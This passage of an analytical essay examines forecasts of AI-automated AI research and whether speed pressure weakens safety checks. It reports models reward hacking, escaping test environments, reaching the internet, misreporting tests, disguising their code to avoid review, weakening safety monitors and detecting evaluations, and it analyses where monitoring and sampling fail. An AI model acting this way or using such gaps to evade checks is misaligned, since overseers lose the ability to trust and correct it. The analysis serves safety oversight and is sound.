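| Improvement in software | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 2 with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 3.5 years | 18 months | 13.2 months | 13.7 months |
| 32 times | 15.5 years | 30 months | 16.9 months | 18.2 months |
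| About 1,000 times | 510 years | 5 years | 19.8 months | 23.9 months |
| About 1 million times | over 500,000 years | 10 years | 20.5 months | 30.4 months |

When *r* is 2 and there is no ceiling, doubling times shrink so quickly that software would become infinitely good after about 20.5 months. That is impossible, so forecasters have to add some limit.

### Three kinds of waiting

In the last column, the first doubling takes six months, and a tenth of that, or 18 days, is waiting that AI can't shorten. Every later doubling includes the same 18 days, so software can never improve at more than ten times its original pace. After a year, this limit has made little difference. Software has doubled about 2.5 times with the limit and 2.6 times without it, and no existing measurement could detect the gap. But by the time software would be a million times better without the limit, it is not quite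 a hundred times better with it.

A training run of fixed length would cause this kind of wait, but experiments could cause a worse one. If harder ideas also need more experiments, and the company has no more chips to run them on, the 18-day wait grows by 41 percent with each doubling. Progress then peaks at 1.7 times its original pace, and the eighth doubling takes longer than the first. But if each doubling of software also halves the computing that an experiment needs, the wait shrinks as fast as the rest of the work, and the pace of progress has no ceiling.

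Waiting takes up 10 percent of the time at the start in all three cases, so the size of a bottleneck today is a poor guide to its eventual effect. A forecaster needs to know whether the wait grows, stays the same or shrinks as software improves.

For a company with a fixed stock of chips, a Cobb-Douglas function gives a simple rule. Each doubling of software multiplies the pace of progress by

2^(*a* × *d* + *b* × *c* − *β*)

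Here *a* is the weight of AI labor and *b* is the weight of experiments. Each doubling of software doubles the useful labor *d* times and the number of useful experiments *c* times. *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up if the exponent is above zero.

Suppose both weights are 0.3, *β* is 0.25, and labor doubles whenever software does (*d* = 1). If better software has no effect on experiments (*c* = 0), the exponent is 0.05, and software must double 20 times for the pace to double. If experiments also double with software (*c* = 1), the exponent is 0.35, and about three doublings are enough.

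The hardest number to estimate is *d*, because other fields offer no precedent. A better variety of wheat doesn't make plant breeders any smarter.

### Forethought's eightfold start

The weights of 0.3 and the *β* of 0.25 are the median values in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Its simulation starts with the same 900-fold increase in thinking as in Forethought's interviews. In the simulation, the supply of chips stays fixed, and the company never pauses to understand what its AI has done or check that it is safe.

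Forethought ran the simulation many times with different inputs. The initial speedup of software progress ranged from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, and *r* ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Software could improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress before reaching its limits, and *r* fell toward zero as it approached them. In 57 percent of runs, AI made at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and in 18 percent it made at least ten years' worth.

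The initial speedup matters most for these results. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so with fixed chips, making three years of progress in one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. An initial speedup of six is enough, even with no further acceleration. Under Forethought's distribution for the initial speedup, which runs from 2 to 32, the chance of at least a sixfold speedup is 60 percent, close to the simulation's 57 percent for three years of progress. Ten years of progress in one requires a twentyfold speedup. The chance of starting with at least that is 17 percent, against 18 percent in the simulation. Over a full year, the runs that accelerate seem to be roughly balanced by those that slow down or reach the limits of software.

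The feedback loop has a clearer effect on short bursts of progress. Making three years of progress in four months requires an 18-fold speedup. Initial speedups alone would be large enough 21 percent of the time, but 41 percent of the simulated runs made that much progress in four months.

Most of Forethought's methods for estimating the initial speedup gave figures between 10 and 28. It chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements. It also used a Cobb-Douglas function, which is equivalent to ρ = 0. If ρ were −0.4 instead, the speedup would be capped at just under six, making it impossible to fit three years of progress into one year.

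Forethought's median *r* of 1.2 is also less certain than it looks. Forethought started with an estimate of 1.4 from research on image recognition. It doubled this to 2.8 because more efficient training produces more capable researchers as well as more of them, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. Then it cut the figure to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer find the easy gains that come with larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns would worsen over time. If the cut for experiment compute had been a half instead of a quarter, the later cuts would have brought *r* to about 0.8, and progress would fade. Leaving out only the doubling would give about 0.6.

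### Tenfold in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues offer a simpler calculation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They start from today's pace, with better software doubling training efficiency every four and a half months. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research to get an *r* of about 1.4. At that value, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year takes about five weeks.

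Chan and colleagues say that the calculation ignores limits on computing and data. Adding the first kind of ceiling, where a tenth of the initial time is a fixed wait, would delay a fivefold pace from month 15 to month 19 and keep the pace from ever reaching tenfold.

The assumed benefit of adding researchers changes the result even more, though it is less visible. Under the averages that Chan and colleagues use, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Forethought's median values imply that it makes progress only 23 percent faster, because researchers duplicate each other's work and share a fixed number of chips. With the same *r* but Forethought's figure, progress would take about six years to become ten times as fast, instead of 17 months. Forecasters who agree about *r*, which determines whether progress accelerates, can therefore still disagree by years about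 how quickly it does.

A gain of 2.6 times from doubling the workforce is hard to believe for a company whose researchers already wait for chips. But Chan and colleagues are cautious in starting from today's pace, because a company that suddenly gained millions of AI researchers would probably speed up at once, as Forethought assumes. They also warn that economists have tested such equations only against growth of a few percent a year.

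### Fifteen percent per point

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. In this loop, better AI adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms, which in turn produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly each step responds to the one before and multiply the results. If the product is above 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration.

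Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop can sustain itself only if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Even if Anthropic's staff were right that AI had since made them four times as productive, the gain would be only about 9 percent per point. Kwa (2026) inferred an uplift of 2.8 times from Anthropic's code, which would put the gain below 7 percent per point. By this measure, the loop was not yet sustaining itself, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

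The threshold depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples, which makes the return to research 1. At the highest rate listed, tenfold a year, the return would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to between 7 and 8 percent per point. The staff survey implies a gain above that threshold and Kwa's estimate implies one below it, so the available data can't show which side Anthropic is on.

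In this model, better AI speeds up algorithmic progress, and better algorithms improve the AI. Shortages of people or computing weaken the first link, because AI adds less if it lacks research taste or if there are too few chips for experiments. A shortage of data weakens the second. The strengths of the links multiply, so one weak link is enough to stop the acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts" that later stall, because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others. If two necessary processes each use half the computing, perfecting one can at most double total efficiency.

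Data could also make progress uneven. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is likely to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers quickly, but a model learning biology may have to wait for laboratory results. AI could therefore improve rapidly at AI research and much more slowly at other work.

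More capable AI also brings in revenue, which pays for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in a larger model, where it can relieve the shortages that weaken the main loop. They expect it to work more slowly than software improvements.

### Five researchers and a 900-fold workforce

Forethought also interviewed five AI researchers in March 2024. After describing the 900-fold workforce, the interviewer asked how much faster than today the leading companies' AI would then improve. Researchers could answer by estimating how quickly AI would make 3, 10 or 30 years' worth of progress.

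| Researcher | Normal progress and the time it would take | Implied speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

Three of the researchers gave estimates for more than one period, and they disagreed about how the speedup would change over time. Researchers 1 and 5 expected a larger speedup over longer periods, while Researcher 4 expected a tenfold speedup that would mostly fade. The researchers also disagreed about ways to save computing, with estimates of the gain from bug-free experiments ranging from 5 percent to fivefold.

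Forethought later used these answers to help choose the initial speedup for its simulation. But the interviewer had told the researchers to assume that computing would keep growing at its usual rate and that extra chips would be available to run the AI workers. The simulation includes neither the growth nor the extra chips, so the answers may be too optimistic for it.

### Telling good ideas from bad ones

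In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) describe interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. After defining an intelligence explosion, the interviewer asked, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?"

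Eleven of the 25 researchers interviewed mentioned computing as a limit, and five mentioned data. These counts don't measure how many researchers consider each limit important. The interviewer had no standard question asking them to choose or rank bottlenecks, so a researcher who thought computing mattered may not have mentioned it.

Fifteen researchers distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to find the ideas harder. Two of them saw validation specifically as the bottleneck, because they thought AI could easily produce many ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. One participant, a PhD student, said that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical.

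If experiments are the only way to tell which ideas are good, having a thousand times as many ideas would make the queue for chips longer. But one researcher at a leading company expected AI to learn to judge ideas, and thought human time would stop being a major constraint once models could reliably evaluate their own answers.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had seen recent progress firsthand, but they also had reasons to believe in their employers' plans. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The participants may therefore have thought about the subject more than most researchers.

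### Eight experts and ten superforecasters

The forecast that policymakers are most likely to have seen comes from a small pilot study. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting events in general. They asked for the probability that progress would be three times as fast for two years, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

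The experts' median answer was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. Both groups then answered again, supposing that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, but the experts' rose only to 20.5 percent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that experts disagree. Its summary of the study says that forecasters' estimates rose to 18 percent when they assumed AI could do month-long projects, but doesn't mention that the experts' estimate stayed almost the same.

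Under a stronger condition, the experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They therefore seem to have expected important bottlenecks to remain after AI could do a month-long project well but before it could replace a researcher completely. Some superforecasters remained much more skeptical even under this condition.

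So few people participated that replacing one or two of them could have changed either median. The question also combined growth in computing with better algorithms, so a company could reach the threshold partly by buying chips. Both groups thought a large acceleration in chips was unlikely and expected post-training to speed up most.

### The forecasts so far

Nobody can yet check Forethought's simulation or the calculation by Chan and colleagues, because both begin when AI can do all of AI research. The pilot study's question covers a two-year period that must end before 2029, so it must begin by January 2027. METR later found that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before, and that progress for all developers was only 1.4 times as fast. Both fall short of a tripling, but the pace only has to average three times the old one over the two years. Twice the old pace in 2027 and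 four times in 2028 would be enough.

The old pace in the question is also the pace from 2018 to 2024, before reasoning models. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress accelerated on three of four measures of AI capabilities, apparently because of those models. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that began in March 2024 and already included some of this acceleration. Today's pace may therefore be more than double the 2018 to 2024 pace, although scores on a capabilities index don't convert neatly into effective compute.

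The estimated speedup can depend heavily on which model a forecaster treats as the start of the faster trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis from a forecasting newsletter, discusses two estimates that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the trend began with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's models were improving 1.86 times as fast as before. If it began with Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, they were improving 4.28 times as fast. A forecaster could have used the same scores to argue that the threefold threshold was still far off or that Anthropic had already passed it.

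## Would removing the delay from safety checks weaken them?

Forethought's simulation leaves out the pauses that real companies take to check whether their AI is safe. The faster the rest of a company's research goes, the more progress it loses during each pause. But a check delays research only if other work has to wait for the result, which isn't the case for several well-known safety checks.

### Which checks make other work wait?

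A company's own staff are usually the first to use a new model, often weeks before its release. Anthropic used to let them start as soon as tests during training suggested the model was ready. For Claude Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour wait, according to the model's system card, a safety document that accompanies a release. During that day, only a small group could use the model while teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Research leaders reviewed the findings before other staff could use the model in agent tools such as Claude Code, where it can act on the company's systems.

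Outside tests before a release take longer. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. A release may have to wait for such a test, but staff can use the model and work on its successor in the meantime. If the company needs those two weeks to prepare the launch anyway, the test doesn't delay the release.

Anthropic's risk reports present its evidence that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and they mostly cover models already in use. For a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence on August 20 and finished on October 26, but no decision under its safety policy depended on the report.

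Faults in training caused the longest documented stoppages. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three of them. In February, the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the assigned task. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments (the tasks and scoring programs used for reinforcement learning) for about a month. In the summer, it paused the riskier environments for several weeks after Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

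| Check or stoppage | Time | What had to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Mythos Preview before internal use | 24 hours | Use of the model in agent tools |
| METR's test of Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days | Possibly the release |
| Training repeated after reward hacking | 3 days | The training run |
| Freeze on training environments | About a month | New and changed environments |
| Pause of riskier environments | Several weeks | Training in those environments |
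| August 2026 risk report | 30 days from the end of the period it covers | Nothing |
| METR's review of its section on AI research | 83 more days | Nothing |

Code changes and training environments also need approval. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads each code change before it can merge. After the freeze, every repaired environment had to pass a new review before entering a training run. Anthropic describes these rules but gives no typical waiting times.

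The new test before internal use took a day, whereas the company lost weeks to faults that earlier checks had missed. Stricter checks on training environments might have saved time. These figures all come from one company, and other developers may test for longer or not at all.

### Why the pressure grows

Suppose a company spends ten weeks building a model and two weeks testing it, and nothing else happens during the tests. Dropping the tests would shorten the cycle from twelve weeks to ten, making research 1.2 times as fast. If AI cuts the building time to two weeks, the cycle with tests takes four weeks, and dropping them would make research twice as fast.

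| Weeks of building | Weeks of testing | Testing's share of the cycle | Speedup from dropping the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 17% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 29% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 3 |

Safety tests take as long and find as much as before, but they take up a larger share of the time because everything else has become faster, as in the Baumol effect. A manager who would never have dropped the tests for a 20 percent gain in speed may find it much harder to turn down a doubling, especially if a competitor has already dropped them. The argument for testing also gets stronger, because two weeks of building now change the model as much as ten weeks used to.

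The tests may also need to get longer. To see what an agent does on the third day of a task, testers have to let it run for three days. Ten business days of outside testing, or two weeks, already take up more than half of the average 26 days between Anthropic's releases.

Checks can also fall behind because there is more to check. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. An automated system flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide about each flag, and faults piled up faster than staff could fix them. The company responded with the month-long freeze, during which it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments it was using. It chose to stop work rather than drop the check, so pressure for speed does not always weaken checks. But a check can also get weaker without anyone deciding to weaken it. Anthropic found that its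 reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training.

### Using a model while the tests run

One way to remove the delay is to test a model while people are using it. In the example with two weeks of building and two of testing, researchers could start using the new model to build the next one while testers examined the new model. The cycle would fall from four weeks to two, just as if the company had dropped the tests.

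Suppose one test in ten finds a fault so serious that the company has to discard the two weeks of work it did while the test ran. It would then lose an average of 0.2 weeks per cycle, whereas waiting for the results would delay every cycle by two weeks.

This calculation assumes that the company can undo the harm. It can throw away a flawed design, but it can't take back confidential data that has leaked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately, and a company could apply the same distinction to its tests. Staff might use a new model immediately for work they can easily redo, but wait for the test results before giving it access to anything where a mistake would be permanent.

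A short assessment can miss worrying behavior, as happened with Mythos Preview. The 24-hour assessment found no sign that the model had coherent goals that conflicted with its developers', and recommended going ahead. Anthropic saw the most worrying behavior only later, while monitoring its staff's everyday use of the model. Anthropic says that its automated auditor struggled to imitate very long tasks, and that the worst behavior was so rare that testers would have needed a great many examples to see it. It adds that a small group of testers couldn't reproduce the variety of ordinary work, and that having only a day encouraged them to look for blatant failures.

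More time would have helped with some of this. But two weeks with the same small group and the same auditor might have missed the same behavior, because ordinary use was the better test. It was also riskier, because it revealed each problem only after the model had acted inside the company. Testing in parallel therefore depends more than the earlier tests did on monitoring that can quickly catch and stop a harmful action.

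### A warning sixteen weeks later

Outside reviews of risk reports show what can happen when nobody waits for a result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published a risk report on August 14 that covered the period up to July 15. The company still placed itself below its early-warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of progress, but SiliconANGLE reported that it was less confident than before that it was below the threshold.

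On November 5, METR published its review of the section on automated research. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By then, 113 days had passed since the date its assessment applied to, and Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

The delay probably did little harm, because METR agreed that the risk was low. If METR had found a high risk, Anthropic's staff would already have been using the models for almost four months. An early-warning threshold is meant to give a company time to prepare, and a review this long uses up much of that time.

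A less thorough review is not necessarily much quicker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a different part of the August report. It was based on the report alone and was relatively lightweight by its own description, but it still came out 67 days after the report. METR (2026) took 29 days to publish a review of Anthropic's February 11 report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Anthropic also had the right to check the text of the October and November reviews before publication, so not all of the delay was spent on analysis.

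Waiting did improve one of METR's judgments. In May, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found the evidence inadequate. The evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that, on this evidence alone, it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because later tests supported it, as did the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Anthropic turned out to be right, but it had been using the model for months based on an argument that METR found too weak.

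### Four cases in 481 million

A company can also save time by checking only a sample. This works well for common faults and badly for rare ones. If a fault appears in a share *f* of all records, the chance that a random sample of *n* records includes at least one example is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

A 95 percent chance requires a sample of about 3/*f* records. The table applies this formula to faults that Anthropic found in 2026. The first three rows are about Mythos Preview or earlier versions of it.

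| Fault | How often it appeared | Records needed for a 95% chance of one example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving itself more access than intended during training | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Trying to get around a restriction during internal use | Under 0.01% | At least 30,000 |
| Clear dishonesty during internal use | Under 0.0002% | At least 1.5 million |
| Reaching the open internet during a cybersecurity test | 4 in 481 million | 360 million |

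The last row comes from Stan (2026), *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If each case was a single transcript, which may not be exactly right, checking a random tenth of the transcripts would have missed all four cases about two times in three. Before these incidents, Anthropic had generally reviewed its evaluations by checking a sample of transcripts afterward.

A company that knows where to look can do far better than a random sample. The same outside partner had built all four of the tests in which models reached the internet. Checking a few runs of every test, including rarely used ones, might have revealed the problem with a tiny fraction of the work. But a company can plan such a sample only for the kinds of fault it has already thought of. The calculation also assumes that reviewers will recognize a fault when they see it, which is hardest when the model's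 work looks competent.

### Letting AI do the checking

A person would need about 4,000 working years to read those 481 million transcripts at one minute each. People could never have done this search, so automating it didn't replace any human review. Removing the human delay therefore makes some checks stronger.

Automated checks can also act sooner than human reviewers. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspicious ones. If a model tries to escape from a test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This adds little delay and can prevent harm that a later human review could only discover.

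Slow human review isn't always careful, either. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers kept up with twice as many code changes partly by approving more of them without comment. A thorough automated check may find more faults than a reviewer who only glances at each change.

Automation can work well for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders who find them, and hundreds of people have taken part. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method at least as good as all of these participants together at getting past its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. It compared an automated system with several months of the outsiders' findings. The search for jailbreaks suits automation because it is easy to tell whether one has worked.

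The evidence for automation is weaker for other faults, which are harder to confirm. Anthropic estimates that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs its engineers missed in claude.ai. This is a strong reason to add Claude to human review, but not to remove the human reviewers. If people catch 90 percent of serious bugs and Claude catches a third of the rest, the share that gets through falls from 10 percent to 6.7 percent. The estimate is also based on failures of a commercial service, which may look nothing like a model's deliberate attempt to hide something.

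The same figure suggests that Claude and human reviewers tend to miss the same bugs. If their mistakes were unrelated, Claude would catch the same share of the bugs people miss as of all bugs. So either Claude catches only about a third of all serious bugs, or the bugs people miss are also unusually hard for Claude.

Shared mistakes are likely to be more common when one version of Claude checks another. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of faults get past both. If the second reviewer can't see half of the faults that the first one misses, and misses 10 percent of the other half, 5.5 percent get past both. The second reviewer then catches less than half of the faults that the first one missed, instead of nine-tenths of them.

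The checker may also be less reliable than it appears. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes examples of Claude reporting a software release as healthy without enough evidence and describing tests it had not run. In another example, Claude tried to pass its code off as a person's to avoid a second review. OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, ABC News reported in October 2026. An AI shouldn't be able to change the system that checks its work, however good that system is.

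Even an excellent automated check can leave people with too much to read. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one transcript in 1,000. Across 481 million transcripts, it would raise 481,000 false alarms. At two minutes each, one person working full time would need about eight years to review them. Four real cases would be mixed in with the false alarms. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right more than 99.999 percent of the time, which may help explain why Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some flags that were correct. A second AI could sort the flags first, but it might dismiss the same real cases that a tired person would.

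### Proofs and interpretability monitors

A mathematical proof avoids the problem of shared mistakes, because a simple program can check every step without relying on the author's judgment. Until recently, such proofs took too long to write for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, after repairing bugs in some of them. Anthropic did this work with a partner, Theorem.

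This is the best case for removing human delay, because the check became both faster and stricter. But a proof covers only the property someone wrote down. For one library that builds programs for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of failure. A person still has to decide whether the property is the one that matters, which can take a good deal of thought.

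Proofs could make the software around a model much safer, including the programs that confine it during tests. They would not have prevented the July incidents by themselves, because those models didn't need to break out. Someone had left the internet connection open by mistake. Proofs also can't yet replace tests of the model's behavior, because nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its users" as a property that a program could prove.

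Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can reveal things that a monitor misses when it reads only the model's words. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a few cases in which the model's internal activity showed it considering how a grader would score its work, although it had written nothing about this. Because interpretability uses different evidence from other checks, it is less likely to share their mistakes.

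Anthropic already uses such tools in some of the monitors it runs every day. But in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. They can supplement other checks without adding much delay, but a company that removed its other tests and relied on these monitors would be going against their developers' advice.

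### What skipping a check costs

Dropping a check saves the most time, and the harm depends on what the check would have found. Companies rarely find out what that is, because they don't usually train one model with a safety check and another without it. Anthropic came close to making this comparison in an experiment it published in August 2026.

Researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. Some had been used in earlier training runs before monitoring caught models exploiting them, and quality reviews had found others. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave nearly as badly in the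 cybersecurity simulations.

The experiment exaggerates the harm of dropping the check, because all 80 environments were faulty. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged just over a tenth of its environments, some for ordinary mistakes. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that checking training material can change how a model behaves, and that the harm from faulty tasks may appear in situations quite unlike them.

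A company can also skip a check by accident. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported that these classifiers failed to run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. They caused no noticeable delay, which may be part of the reason nobody noticed for eleven months that they were missing. Work stops when a required approval doesn't arrive, so someone asks why, but it carries on as usual when a background filter fails. A company that replaces approvals with automatic checks therefore needs to confirm that those checks are running.

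The rules can also change. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and new versions took effect on April 29, May 26 and July 8. Nothing outside the company prevents it from removing a check in a revision because the check has become burdensome. Revisions can also make rules stricter or clearer, and frequent changes may be sensible when models change so quickly.

### When a longer test finds nothing more

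Some tests can no longer find faults however long they run, so the reasoning above does not apply to them. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks METR used to test Mythos Preview would have taken a person 16 hours or more, and METR called its results in that range unstable. The problem had already appeared with the previous model, Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that model a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Running the same tests for another month would hardly narrow that range, because there were too few long tasks to tell strong models apart.

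METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. One reason is that many of these tasks require judgment and have no answer a program can check. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the newest models borderline above its bar for designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

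Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn could allow dangerous abilities to go unnoticed before release. Anthropic estimated from Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of the transcripts from its main behavioral tests. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, repeating the test only produces more misleading evidence.

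Outside testers face these limits too. METR ran only a few tests of its own when it assessed Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. This information gave METR far more material than it could have produced in ten business days, but METR's conclusions depended on the quality of Anthropic's measurements.

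AI can also fix the faults that tests reveal, which could help safety research keep up with faster AI research. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of bad behavior, such as violating people's privacy. It succeeded on all ten without making the models less capable. But once a model has been trained to do better on a benchmark, a good score on that benchmark is weaker evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere, so testers need new benchmarks that the training did not use.

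Much of the time needed for good testing therefore goes into preparing the tests. A company can do this before the model exists, so that it adds nothing to the delay once the model arrives. For example, if testers want three people to try each of 50 tasks, and each task takes a person 40 hours, they need 6,000 hours of skilled work. METR had only estimates of how long people would take on many of its longest tasks, probably because measuring those times is so expensive.

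Anthropic similarly concluded, in a later review of its 24-hour window, that it should have tried out its tests on an even earlier version of Mythos Preview to avoid spending part of the day fixing them. This would make a short wait more useful without lengthening it. It would help least with behavior that nobody has thought to test for, and Mythos Preview's most worrying behavior was discovered only once people were using it for ordinary work.

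## Should some delays be kept on purpose?

Slow research gives safety staff time to work without anyone having to set it aside. During a three-month training run, for example, they can prepare tests for the resulting model. If companies shorten their runs and AI speeds up the work between runs, most of that time disappears. A company or a government could replace it with a deliberate bottleneck, such as a required wait or a cap on the chips researchers use, which would keep slowing research even as other steps got faster.

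On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees at leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

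Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as choosing how fast development goes, whereas a pause stops progress and may let it resume later in worse conditions. Leicht complains that nobody has agreed on how pacing would work. By December there were at least three candidates: a waiting period, a cap on computing and a limit on the models.

### A wait before each new model helps

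Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside each company, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

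The speed limit is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make later models more capable. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

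If each model has to help build the next one, adding a 60-day wait to each cycle limits research to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait limits it to about four. As with long training runs, a company could exceed these limits by overlapping generations.

The wait also doesn't limit how much better each model is. Researchers can keep using the previous model, and if it already speeds up progress tenfold, they will make 20 months of normal progress in 60 days.

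To see how much delay this leaves, suppose a company finishes a new model every 60 days. Progress starts at twice the normal pace and speeds up with each new model, so that the pace doubles for every year's worth of normal progress the company has made.

| Day | Years' worth of progress if new models help immediately | If they help after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 240 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
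| 360 | 7.2 | 3.3 |

The company that waits reaches 7.2 years' worth of progress on about day 465, which is 105 days late. The delay is longer than a single wait because each model is a little worse than it would have been, so it helps less with the next one. But the delay is much shorter than all the waits added together, because research continues during the waits.

More detailed simulations give similar results. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect on two earlier milestones.

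| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

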